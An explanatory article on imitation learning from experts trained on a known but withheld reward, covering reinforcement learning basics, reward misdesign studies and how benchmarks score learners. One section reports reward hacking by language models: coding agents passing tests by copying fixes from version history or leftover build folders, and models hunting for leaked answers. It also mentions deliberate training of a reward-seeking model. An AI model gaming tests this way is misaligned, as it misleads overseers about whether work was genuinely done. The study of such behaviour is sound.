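# Imitation learning from experts trained on a hidden reward

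## The setup and the ideas it rests on

Imitation learning from experts trained on a hidden reward is an experimental design in machine learning. Researchers write a reward function, a rule that scores each action an agent can take in a task, and a training algorithm uses those scores to produce a skilled agent, the expert. The researchers record the expert's behaviour and give the recordings, but not the reward function, to another agent, the learner, which must learn to reproduce that behaviour. They then use the reward function to measure how well the learner did.

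The experiment represents the many tasks that people want machines to do but nobody knows how to express as a formula. Demonstrations might take the formula's place. Whether the experiment represents these tasks fairly depends on its details, and explaining those details requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The usual formal description, also used in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor. One can write down all five if the task is small enough.

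In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor, and the episode (one complete run of the task) ends when it reaches cell 5. The state is the information about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the cell number. There are two actions, left and right. The transitions determine where each action leads: right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, and left from cell 1 leaves the agent in place because it hits a wall. In general, a transition is the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In this corridor, the same action from the same cell always has the same result, but on a slippery floor, right might fail to move the agent one time in ten.

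The reward is a number that depends on the state and the action. Each step subtracts 1 and arriving in cell 5 adds 10, so an ordinary step has reward −1 and the step from cell 4 to cell 5 has reward −1 + 10 = 9. This rule is the corridor's true reward, and it is the only part of the description that makes cell 5 worth reaching.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "flip a coin in every cell". The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. An agent that walks straight to the end collects −1 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 6. If it turns back once, it takes six steps and gets 4. If it bumps into the wall once before setting off, it takes five steps and gets 5. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return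 over the randomness in the policy and the transitions.

Many tasks also discount later rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward that comes $t$ steps after the start counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, and the direct walk is worth 6. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 9 × 0.729, or about 3.85. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and since both actions in cell 1 give a reward of −1, the agent has no reason to prefer either. Gammelli and colleagues note that practitioners commonly pick a value close to 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when an episode never ends. Without it, an agent that pushes against the wall forever loses 1 per step without limit, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ its total loss is 10.

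How does an agent find the direct walk if nobody tells it the way? One standard algorithm, Q-learning, works with a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$: the return the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the agent corrects one entry. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that joins economics to machine learning, give the rule in essentially this form:

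$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the state it has just entered, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Let the table start at zero, with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both 1 to keep the arithmetic easy. The first time the agent stumbles from cell 4 into cell 5, the entry for "right in cell 4" becomes 9. When it next steps from cell 3 to cell 4, the entry for "right in cell 3" becomes −1 + 9 = 8. Later steps put 7 into the entry for cell 2 and 6 into the entry for cell 1, and 6 is the return of the direct walk. The payment at the far end has worked its way back to the start, and an agent that picks the larger entry in each cell now walks straight there. (It does have to keep trying actions that look worse for a while. In a larger task it may otherwise settle on something mediocre and never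 find the payment.)

Each of those corrections contains $r$. Without $r$ in the rule, the agent's entries would never become meaningful, however long it moved around the corridor.

### What the expert leaves behind

Once training is over, the expert walks the corridor and a computer logs the walk. A full log looks like this.

| Step | Cell | Action | Next cell | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | right | 2 | −1 |
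| 2 | 2 | right | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | right | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | right | 5 | 9 |

A demonstration records only the cell and the action, not the reward. The expert produces four state-action pairs: (1, right), (2, right), (3, right), (4, right). A reader cannot tell from these pairs that steps are penalized or that the reward function includes the number 10.

Demonstration data usually have this form outside toy corridors too. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), the typical dataset consists of state-action pairs and omits the reward. The form also does not depend on the expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists a person with a keyboard or joystick, a scripted controller and a previously trained policy as possible sources. A person walking down the corridor would leave the same four pairs, though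 that person never had a reward function to maximise. The substitution is tempting because an algorithm that reads only state-action pairs can run on either kind of data without modification.

The rules for the learner vary somewhat. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) states a strict version, in which the learner gets sample trajectories (the sequences of states and actions from whole episodes), cannot ask the expert for more during training, and receives no reinforcement signal. These rules don't settle whether the learner may practise. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) separates algorithms that work from a fixed set of recordings from algorithms that may also act in the environment without observing rewards. In the corridor, a learner of the second kind could try going left from cell 3 and find itself in cell 2, but it would not find out that the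 detour had reduced its reward.

### A policy or a reward

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, defines imitation learning as learning a policy from expert demonstrations without a reward function. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which uses the pairs to learn to predict the expert's action in a given cell. From four pairs, it learns the rule "go right", which can be used directly as a policy.

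Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Getting a policy from the learned reward still requires running reinforcement learning on it.

Suppose an inverse method infers from the four pairs a reward of −1 per step and nothing for arrival. Under that function, the direct walk has a return of −4 and any detour has a lower return, so the direct walk is the best policy, as it is under the true reward. The learned function still differs from the true reward because it omits the 10 for arrival.

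The inverse problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated it for Markov decision processes and derived three algorithms. They already treated it as a key issue that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

A robot needs a policy to act, but knowing the reward can help it in places the expert never went. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that should cross a city quickly and has only an expert's routes to learn from. Cloning teaches it to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. An inverse method might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and that preference still applies on unfamiliar streets. Ng and Russell also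 argued that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. The corridor is too simple to show this, because its policy is just "go right". In a maze of a thousand cells, though, a policy may need an entry for every cell, while the reward "minus 1 per step, 10 at the exit" stays the same length.

Researchers use the terms "imitation learning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" inconsistently. Gammelli and colleagues treat inverse reinforcement learning as one of two main strategies for imitation learning, which aims to reproduce an expert's behaviour. Rawat and Rust distinguish imitation learning, which summarises what people do, from inverse reinforcement learning, which uncovers the preferences behind it. Either usage is fine as long as it is clear what a method outputs, because that determines what success can mean. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement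 Learning* (2026) uses two measures. One is the distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectories, which anyone can estimate from recordings. The other is the error in the learned reward's parameters, which can be computed only if the true reward is known.

### A test that uses what the method does without

The experiment has five parts. The true reward, also called the ground-truth reward, is coded into the task and gives −1 per step and 10 on arrival. The trained expert is the policy that reinforcement learning produces from this reward. The demonstrations are the expert's state-action pairs. The learner imitates the expert from these demonstrations without seeing the true reward. The scorer is code that applies the true reward to the learner's own episodes and reports the return.

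A learner that copies the expert perfectly scores 6. One that ignores the demonstrations and flips a coin in every cell needs 20 steps on average, so its average score is −10. Most learners score between these two values.

The word "true" describes the reward function's role in the experiment, not its quality. The function the programmer coded can differ from the intended goal, which is what people actually want from the system. For example, the owner of the corridor may want someone who walks quietly, but a return of 6 doesn't show how much noise the walker made.

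Imitation learning is meant for tasks whose reward nobody can write down. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* recommends it for cases where human experts can easily show the desired behaviour but cannot program it. Rawat and Rust contrast chess, where the reward is plain (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what reward function to use. Hand-written rewards can also go wrong in unforeseen ways. The experiment, however, needs a task with a known reward, like chess or the corridor, because that reward is used to train the expert and to compute the return for scoring.

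Anyone who can run this experiment has no practical need for the imitator it produces, because they can train an agent directly on the coded reward, such as "minus 1 per step, 10 on arrival". They have already done so, since that agent is the expert. In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may be the better choice where experience is easy to collect, for instance in a good simulator. A simulated benchmark with a coded reward fits that description, so their advice suggests that imitation is a poor practical choice there, although the benchmark is convenient for studying it.

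The oddity already appears in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where Abbeel and Ng (2004) tried to recover an expert's unknown reward function and proved that their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert even if it never recovers that function. In the corridor, for example, a learner that optimises "minus 1 per step, nothing for arrival" has the wrong function but still scores the full 6. Abbeel and Ng measured performance by the same unknown reward. A proof can do this because it can refer to a function that nobody knows, but an experiment that reports a score has to evaluate the function, so somebody must know it.

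Hiding a known reward from the learner resembles an ordinary exam, in which the examiner picks a problem with a known answer and keeps the answer from the pupils. The comparison holds only if the answer stays hidden and the exam problems resemble the ones the pupils will face later. Neither condition is guaranteed in this setup. The researchers who tune the learner usually have access to the true reward. A trained expert is also an unusual demonstrator, because an optimiser shaped its behaviour around a single explicit function, and we can't safely assume the same of a person wiping a table.

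## What hand-written rewards cost and what demonstrations save

The corridor's reward fits on one line and works at the first attempt. For most useful tasks, the designer has to develop the reward by trial and error. The designer writes a proxy, a formula that should rise when the agent does what people want, and trains an agent on it. When the agent does something odd, the designer patches the formula and trains again, until the behaviour looks acceptable or time runs out. This process is called reward engineering, and people often collect demonstrations to avoid it.

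Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object to the loop because a reward function should define the problem, and designers instead keep changing the problem to suit whichever algorithm they are using. They also suspect that designers test each version with short training runs and then train the final agent for longer. If so, they use the final reward function under conditions in which they never tested it.

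### Sparse and shaped rewards

The simplest reward formula gives points only for success, and is called a sparse reward. In the corridor, a reward of 10 for reaching cell 5 and 0 otherwise is enough, because even an agent that moves at random soon gets there. But if random moves never reach the goal, every episode returns zero and the agent has nothing to learn from.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the agent could learn to lift a brick and, separately, to stack one that started in its gripper. It could not learn to do both in sequence, because random movements almost never grasp a brick and then put it in the right place.

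The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which adds payments for partial progress. The researchers tried several, each adding to the one before.

| Reward | Payments | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 for stacked bricks | nothing |
| Grasp shaping | also 0.25 for a lifted brick | to grasp, slowly |
| Reach and grasp shaping | also 0.125 for fingers near the brick | to grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
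| Full composite | also payments that rise as the hand nears the brick and as the held brick nears its place | the whole task |

Designing the reward was messier than it looks in the table. In one version, the agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, because every grip earned the same reward for lifting. In another, it held the brick without stacking it. The reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began, so for an agent that had not yet discovered the larger stacking reward, moving on from grasping only lowered its reward. In a third, the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. The code used the position of one point on the brick to judge whether the arm had lifted it, and the researchers had chosen the wrong point.

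Careless reward shaping can produce the wrong behavior even in the corridor. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right to speed up learning. The direct walk now returns 6 + 12 = 18. But an agent that steps left and then right again loses 2 for the two steps and gains 3, for a net gain of 1. It can repeat this for as long as the episode lasts, so the best policy is now to delay arriving.

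The repair is to charge 3 for every move to the left. A detour then costs 2, as it did originally, and every route from cell 1 to cell 5 collects exactly 12 in bonuses, so the bonuses no longer favour one route over another. Ng, Harada and Russell gave the general form in 1999. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, here three times the cell number, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

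to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Shaping of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. Designers often skip it. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers on autonomous driving that they reviewed. They examined eight of those 13 in detail, and none of the eight offered any guarantee that the shaping was safe.

### Two cases from 2026

Companies that train language models repeat the same cycle with larger agents and vaguer goals. ChatGPT once had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI used a reward signal to encourage in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to that signal. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's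 responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy instructions. Training applied the reward only when those instructions were present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, and to later training that reused some of the model's own goblin-filled answers as examples to copy. The company removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, so OpenAI gave it a written instruction about goblins instead. The goblins were harmless, but the case is useful because it shows how slow the watching step was. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025 and found the cause only months later, even with staff and users all looking at the output.

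Training for coding agents often treats a passing set of tests as the reward. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its model passed tests by copying the finished fix from the project's version history or the missing code from a leftover build folder. The environments were then patched by deleting the revealing history and the spare copies, and by protecting the test files from tampering.

Such patches close one route at a time. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested leading models in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every model searched for it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui believes that the models learned to do this in leaky training environments. That is plausible, although Gui tested only finished models and did not observe their training. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a similar conjecture about scientific questions, that training does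 not favour deriving the answer over searching for it because the reward for matching the final answer is the same either way.

Using a written reward now also means working to prevent all this. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic describes a model that it deliberately trained on exploitable environments and that learned to exploit them. It also mentions putting significant effort into preventing this in its normal training runs. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the field has no fix that keeps working as models become more capable.

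### How practitioners write rewards

The driving study suggests that these cases reflect more than bad luck or unusual tasks. Its 19 papers include every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that the reviewers could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. The reviewers worked out the full reward function for ten of the 19, mostly by writing to the authors.

They then compared a drive in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. The returns could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the drive that crashed the higher return. This can happen when the rewards for half a trip's progress exceed the penalty for the collision.

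The two functions that passed did badly on a finer test, which looks for the crash risk at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked. If $p$ is the chance of a successful trip, the break-even point satisfies

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the return. With 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −90 for a crash, $p$ is 0.9, so this reward function would approve of a car that crashes on nearly one trip in ten. Converted into kilometres per collision, none of the nine published functions demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards don't apply.)

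Lenient collision penalties have a practical defence, because under a large one a beginner that crashes constantly will correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a difficulty, but they would keep the true penalty fixed in the task description and have the training procedure start with a small one and raise it as the driving improves. Few designers seem to plan this way. In all eight papers that described how the reward was chosen, the designers had used trial and error.

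For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design rewards for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1.

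The participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when fed and 0 when hungry was correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants wrote something more elaborate. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 participants' rewards led to the right behaviour. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 14 participants' rewards still worked, so 16 of the 30 participants (53%) had written a reward that did not describe the task.

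One participant set the rewards by ranking the agent's four possible states. Being fed and not thirsty was best, so it got 1, and being hungry and thirsty was worst, so it got −1. Quenching thirst seemed better than relieving hunger, so "hungry but not thirsty" got 0.3 and "fed but thirsty" got −0.35. The ranking is reasonable, but as a reward function it gives the agent 0.3 for every step it stands at the water and stays hungry. A trip to food nine steps away ends without thirst only about 39% of the time ($0.9^9$), and a thirsty agent cannot eat when it arrives. The best policy under this reward function is therefore to drink until time runs out. Most participants (83%) ranked states in this way, and only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time.

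In the same study, Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward function that suits one algorithm suits another. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with a discount factor of 0.99 and again with 0.8, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. They also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their final choice. This is weaker evidence, because participants were counted if another reward function they had tried did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms, which may not have been the one they were using. A single grid world is also a narrow basis for general conclusions, though larger tasks are unlikely to be easier to describe. The researchers think their results give some support to methods that treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer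 wanted.

### The case for showing

A person steering the Hungry Thirsty agent with arrow keys would not stand at the water for 200 steps. Almost anyone can do the task after a minute's explanation, including people who would have set the four reward values wrongly. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes the general hope that a learner copying an expert will reach the goal in the way the expert intends, without using loopholes the programmer failed to foresee.

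Driving demonstrations can capture preferences that a reward formula leaves out. Knox and colleagues tried to write the apparently easy part of a driving reward, progress towards the destination, and began with the fraction of the route completed. Under that measure, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though passengers would prefer the second. A taxi driver who has never thought about the measure would still take passengers all the way, so the driver's recordings would show complete trips.

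Ng and Russell's argument for inverse reinforcement learning, that a reward can describe a task much more briefly than a policy can, matters most when circumstances change. According to *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of Stanford lecture notes, the expert's best policy may not suit a robot with a different body, but a learned reward might carry over.

### How much labour the demonstrations save

Usable demonstrations can be hard to record. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reports recording 100 demonstrations of a simulated robot stacking six blocks. The researchers rejected more than half because the tower fell when they let go of a block. A recording of a person can also lack data the learner needs. Popov and colleagues point out that a policy that directly sets a robot's motor torques needs torques to imitate, and a human demonstration may not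 include them.

The brick-stacking project does provide evidence that demonstrations save work. When the researchers started each episode at a random point along a successful run, the agent sometimes began with the brick nearly in place, and the plain sparse reward was then enough. The agent learned the whole task within a million steps of experience, compared with up to ten million when it started from scratch with shaped rewards. It no longer needed the carefully designed rewards for reaching and grasping. The paper notes that a human could have provided the successful runs, but they came from a controller that had already been trained, so some of the saved labour may have been done earlier.

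Every experiment with a trained expert is flawed as a measure of labour, because the number of demonstrations leaves out the reward engineering that produced the expert. Once the expert exists, generating another hundred demonstrations takes little computing time. A result such as "the learner needed only ten demonstrations" therefore shows how much data a method uses, but very little about how much work it would save someone who has no reward function.

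A human demonstrator needs to be able to do the task, whereas someone writing a reward needs to understand reinforcement learning. For stacking boxes or driving, demonstrators are much easier to find. Some of the work of designing a reward remains, though in a different form. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate from camera images how far a robot has got with a task, which can then serve as a reward. Annotators divided 3,156 recordings of two warehouse jobs, nearly 16 hours in all, into stages such as grasp, scan, place and reset, and marked 418 stretches in which the robot was making a mistake. The researchers also set by hand how much of the total progress each stage is worth, much as Popov and colleagues did when they set 0.25 for a grasp.

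### What people still choose by hand

A learner that never sees a reward function still depends on decisions that resemble reward design. The most obvious is the choice of features, the measurements from which a learned reward may be built up. Many inverse methods assume

$$R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features that the designer picks and $w$ is a list of weights that the algorithm infers. Suppose that the features in the corridor are "took a step" and "arrived". The owner wants a quiet walker, and the demonstrator tiptoes. No choice of weights can express the preference, because nothing in $\phi$ measures noise. The designer has left it out just as surely as if the reward had been written by hand.

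A neural network can replace the list of attributes, and Knox and colleagues agree that this could remove the problem of choosing them. The designer still has to choose a class of reward functions, which limits the information the reward can depend on. For example, a network that takes only camera images as input cannot respond to the sound of footsteps. Adversarial imitation does not need to infer a task reward, but it needs a formula to turn the discriminator's output into a reward, and the form of that formula can by itself favour long or short episodes.

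Someone also has to decide when an episode ends. In the corridor the answer is obvious, but Popov and colleagues cut their episodes from 150 steps to 50 to suit a setup in which the agent started partway through the task. Such choices are easy to leave out of a paper. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step length.

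The designer must also choose whose behaviour to record. The Stanford notes cite an experiment in which people demonstrated good driving in a simulator and afterwards judged their own driving too aggressive. A learner that matched those recordings perfectly would drive in a way its teachers disliked. Choosing calmer drivers would help, but whoever chooses them has to decide what good driving is, and the demonstrations were meant to spare the designer that decision.

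### Comparisons and rewards written by models

Instead of performing the task, a person can watch two attempts and say which is better. An algorithm then looks for a reward function that makes those answers likely. A common model of the choice is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the returns of the two attempts under the learned reward. If one walk down the corridor returns 6 and another 4, the model expects a person to choose the first about 88% of the time. The person never writes down a number.

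In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues build a research programme on feedback of this kind. They explicitly assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In block stacking, for example, a person who keeps knocking over the tower can still tell which tower is standing. Giving demonstrations takes more skill, because people must know roughly how to act at every step, and a learner that copies them will not usually become much better than they are. The assumption is weaker when an outcome is hard to judge, as it is for a long piece of software, and Leike and colleagues do not promise that the approach will succeed.

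Recent robotics work also uses comparisons to learn from failed attempts, since demonstration datasets tend to consist of successes. Wang and colleagues describe a reward model called Robometer that adds comparisons between recordings for this purpose. Replacing the human judge with a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, reduces the human work that comparisons require. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, object that such judgements are often too sparse to teach fine control, and that large reward models need a lot of computation to run across many simulations at once. However, they are arguing for a competing method and do not include a preference-based method among their baselines.

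Their own method still uses a reward function written as code, but GPT-5 writes and revises it instead of an engineer. GPT-5 reads a plain-language instruction, splits it into subtasks and writes several candidate reward functions. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each. GPT-5 then watches videos of the agents, scores them on each subtask, describes what went wrong and rewrites the best candidate. It repeats this process five times.

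On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, agents trained on the resulting rewards succeeded 90% of the time. The benchmark's own human-written shaped rewards led to 74% success, and sparse rewards to 17%. An earlier system called Eureka, in which the model sees training statistics but no video, reached 87%. On four harder tasks for a simulated humanoid, the new method succeeded 42% of the time and the human-written rewards 8%. Eureka succeeded slightly more often than the new method on these tasks, but its agents often did not follow instructions about how to do them, for instance throwing a package they had been told to push to a target.

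The new system's humanoid also began with a shortcut, leaning on the package with its torso. It reached the target every time, but a model that rated how well the humanoid followed the instruction in the videos gave it only 0.30 out of 1. GPT-5 identified that the humanoid wasn't using its hands and rewrote the code to reward forward motion only when both hands were touching the box. After further rounds, the rating rose to 0.68. This fixed a real loophole, but it took a great deal of training, with five rounds of eight candidates for each humanoid task. The researchers also had to write the humanoid instructions themselves because the benchmark had none. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the agent from exploring throws, much as the reward for grasping had kept the 2017 robot from stacking.

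The obedience ratings need some caution. GPT-4.1 produced them from video, and the method's five rounds had been used to improve what GPT-5 saw in video, so flaws that both models miss would raise the score unnoticed. Rewards inferred from demonstrations or comparisons are no easier to check. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the function it should match, which nobody knows for driving.

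## How the expert is made and why the reward is withheld

Simulated benchmarks avoid this problem because a programmer has already written the reward function. Researchers train an expert on that reward, record some of its episodes, and often discard most of the recorded steps. They delete the rewards from the recordings before training and scoring the learner.

### From a task to a set of recordings

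Ho and Ermon worked through these steps in 2016, and later researchers copied many of the details. They chose nine control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. Each task had a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) defined in OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated tasks. In one task, HalfCheetah, a two-legged cheetah seen in profile earns reward for running forwards and loses a little for effort.

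In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) counted 66 environments in the work they reviewed, but six of them, including HalfCheetah, accounted for more than 80% of all uses. This worries them because five of the six vary little from one episode to the next, so a learner can do well by steering into states it has on record and replaying what the expert did there.

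Ho and Ermon made their experts by running TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small, on the true costs. The expert is the policy the researchers have when they stop training, which isn't guaranteed to be the best possible one. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), for example, training stopped once the return had almost levelled off, typically after about 20 million steps of practice.

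Recording is the easy part because, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* explains, it requires no access to how the expert makes its decisions. Many experts choose their actions partly at random, so the recordings contain some noise. Ho and Ermon's datasets were small. For HalfCheetah, they used 4 to 25 trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each, so the largest dataset had about 1,250 pairs.

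Withholding the rewards may just mean ignoring the reward column in a dataset. Public datasets often include rewards because they are also used for offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on fixed recordings and their rewards. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) presents a library of 338 such datasets, in which every episode includes its step-by-step rewards and their sum. A researcher who uses one for imitation learning must keep these rewards from the learner.

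### Keeping every twentieth step

An episode of one of the running tasks lasts up to 1,000 steps, so 50 pairs are a small sample of it. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) replicated Ho and Ermon's setup, which starts at a random offset and keeps every 20th step. They explained that this thinning is meant to make the task harder, since behavioural cloning is competitive with Ho and Ermon's more elaborate algorithm when it has full trajectories.

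The corridor shows why thinning hurts cloning. If the researchers keep every second pair of the expert's walk, the learner has (1, right) and (3, right) but nothing for cells 2 and 4. The simplest form of cloning copies the expert's action frequencies where it has data and picks actions at random where it has none, so the cloned agent goes left or right with equal probability in cells 2 and 4. It needs 8 steps on average instead of 4, and its average return drops from 6 to 2. A learner that may practise can avoid this, because it can try going left from cell 2 and find that it then passes through cell 1 more often than the expert appears to in the recordings.

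Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, object that thinning artificially "masks" states. They trained cloning on one complete trajectory and added weight decay, a standard penalty that discourages a network from memorising its data. Cloning then nearly matched the expert. Their explanation is that the simulated running tasks are almost deterministic and always start from nearly the same position, so an agent that copies the first action correctly arrives at the next state in the recording, copies the action there too, and so keeps following the recording.

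The theory they cite fits this account. With $|S|$ states, episodes of length $H$ and $m$ expert trajectories, cloning's shortfall in return is at worst of the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,H}{m} \ \text{ in a deterministic task, and } \ \frac{|S|\,H^2}{m} \ \text{ in general.}$$

The extra factor of $H$ arises because the agent may leave the recorded path early by chance and then act badly for the rest of the episode. A complete trajectory in a deterministic task removes that danger, but thinning the trajectory brings some of it back.

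Thinning the trajectories can therefore change which algorithm performs best. In Li and colleagues' tests, ValueDice, which had seemed to beat cloning, did well with complete trajectories but failed with thinned ones, while Kostrikov and colleagues' method still worked. The objection is a good reason not to conclude from thinned data that cloning needs many demonstrations. It is a weaker argument against thinning itself, since Li and colleagues accept that recordings with gaps are common in practice.

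Cloning from a single trajectory does not always work so well, either. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), cloning with one expert trajectory scored about 2 out of 100 or less on three of four movement tasks. Different expert data or less careful tuning could explain the difference.

### The normalised score

A return of 4,000 means little to a reader who doesn't know the task, and averaging returns over tasks would let the one with the largest numbers dominate. Researchers therefore rescale. Gavenski and colleagues give the usual formula, in which $G$ is the average return under the true reward:

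$$\text{score} = \frac{G(\text{learner}) - G(\text{random})}{G(\text{expert}) - G(\text{random})}$$

A learner that does no better than random actions scores 0, and one that matches the expert scores 1. In the corridor, the agent cloned from thinned data scores (2 + 10)/(6 + 10) = 0.75.

For HalfCheetah, Ho and Ermon published an average return of −282.43 for a random policy and 4,463.46 for the expert. With 25 trajectories, their own algorithm, which practises in the simulator, reached 4,840.07. Its score is

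$$\frac{4840.07 + 282.43}{4463.46 + 282.43} = \frac{5122.50}{4745.89} \approx 1.08$$

Behavioural cloning on the same data reached 3,718.58, a score of 0.84. With only 4 trajectories, it reached −493.62, a score of −0.04, which is slightly worse than moving at random.

Many papers multiply the score by 100, and readers tend to compare these numbers across papers. These comparisons are valid only if the papers use the same expert. Younis and colleagues trained new experts for their HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets, and these earned 1.34 and 1.49 times as much reward as the reference experts of D4RL, the older standard collection. A learner that scores 100 on the D4RL scale would score roughly 75 on HalfCheetah and 67 on Walker2d when measured against the new experts.

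The formula also uses the expert as the standard of good performance. Gavenski and colleagues imagine a task in which a return of 100 is optimal, a random policy gets 0 and the learner gets 75. The learner's score is 1 if the expert also gets 75, but 0.75 if the expert gets 100.

### Scores above 1

An imitator can beat the expert it imitates by leaving out the expert's noise. Suppose the researchers stop the corridor expert's training early, when it still goes left one time in ten. Its average return is then about 5.16. A learner that copies the most common action in each cell always goes right, returns 6 and scores about 1.06. Similarly, in larger tasks, researchers often test a policy by having it take its average action instead of a randomly drawn one. Li and colleagues consider this important for good results.

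Scores also depend on the choice of reference. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, a score of 100 represents D4RL's reference expert, but the expert data that the learners imitated scored 113 on the Hopper task and 88 on HalfCheetah. The new method scored about 109 on Hopper, above the reference but below the expert data. On HalfCheetah it scored about 90, below the reference but slightly above the expert data.

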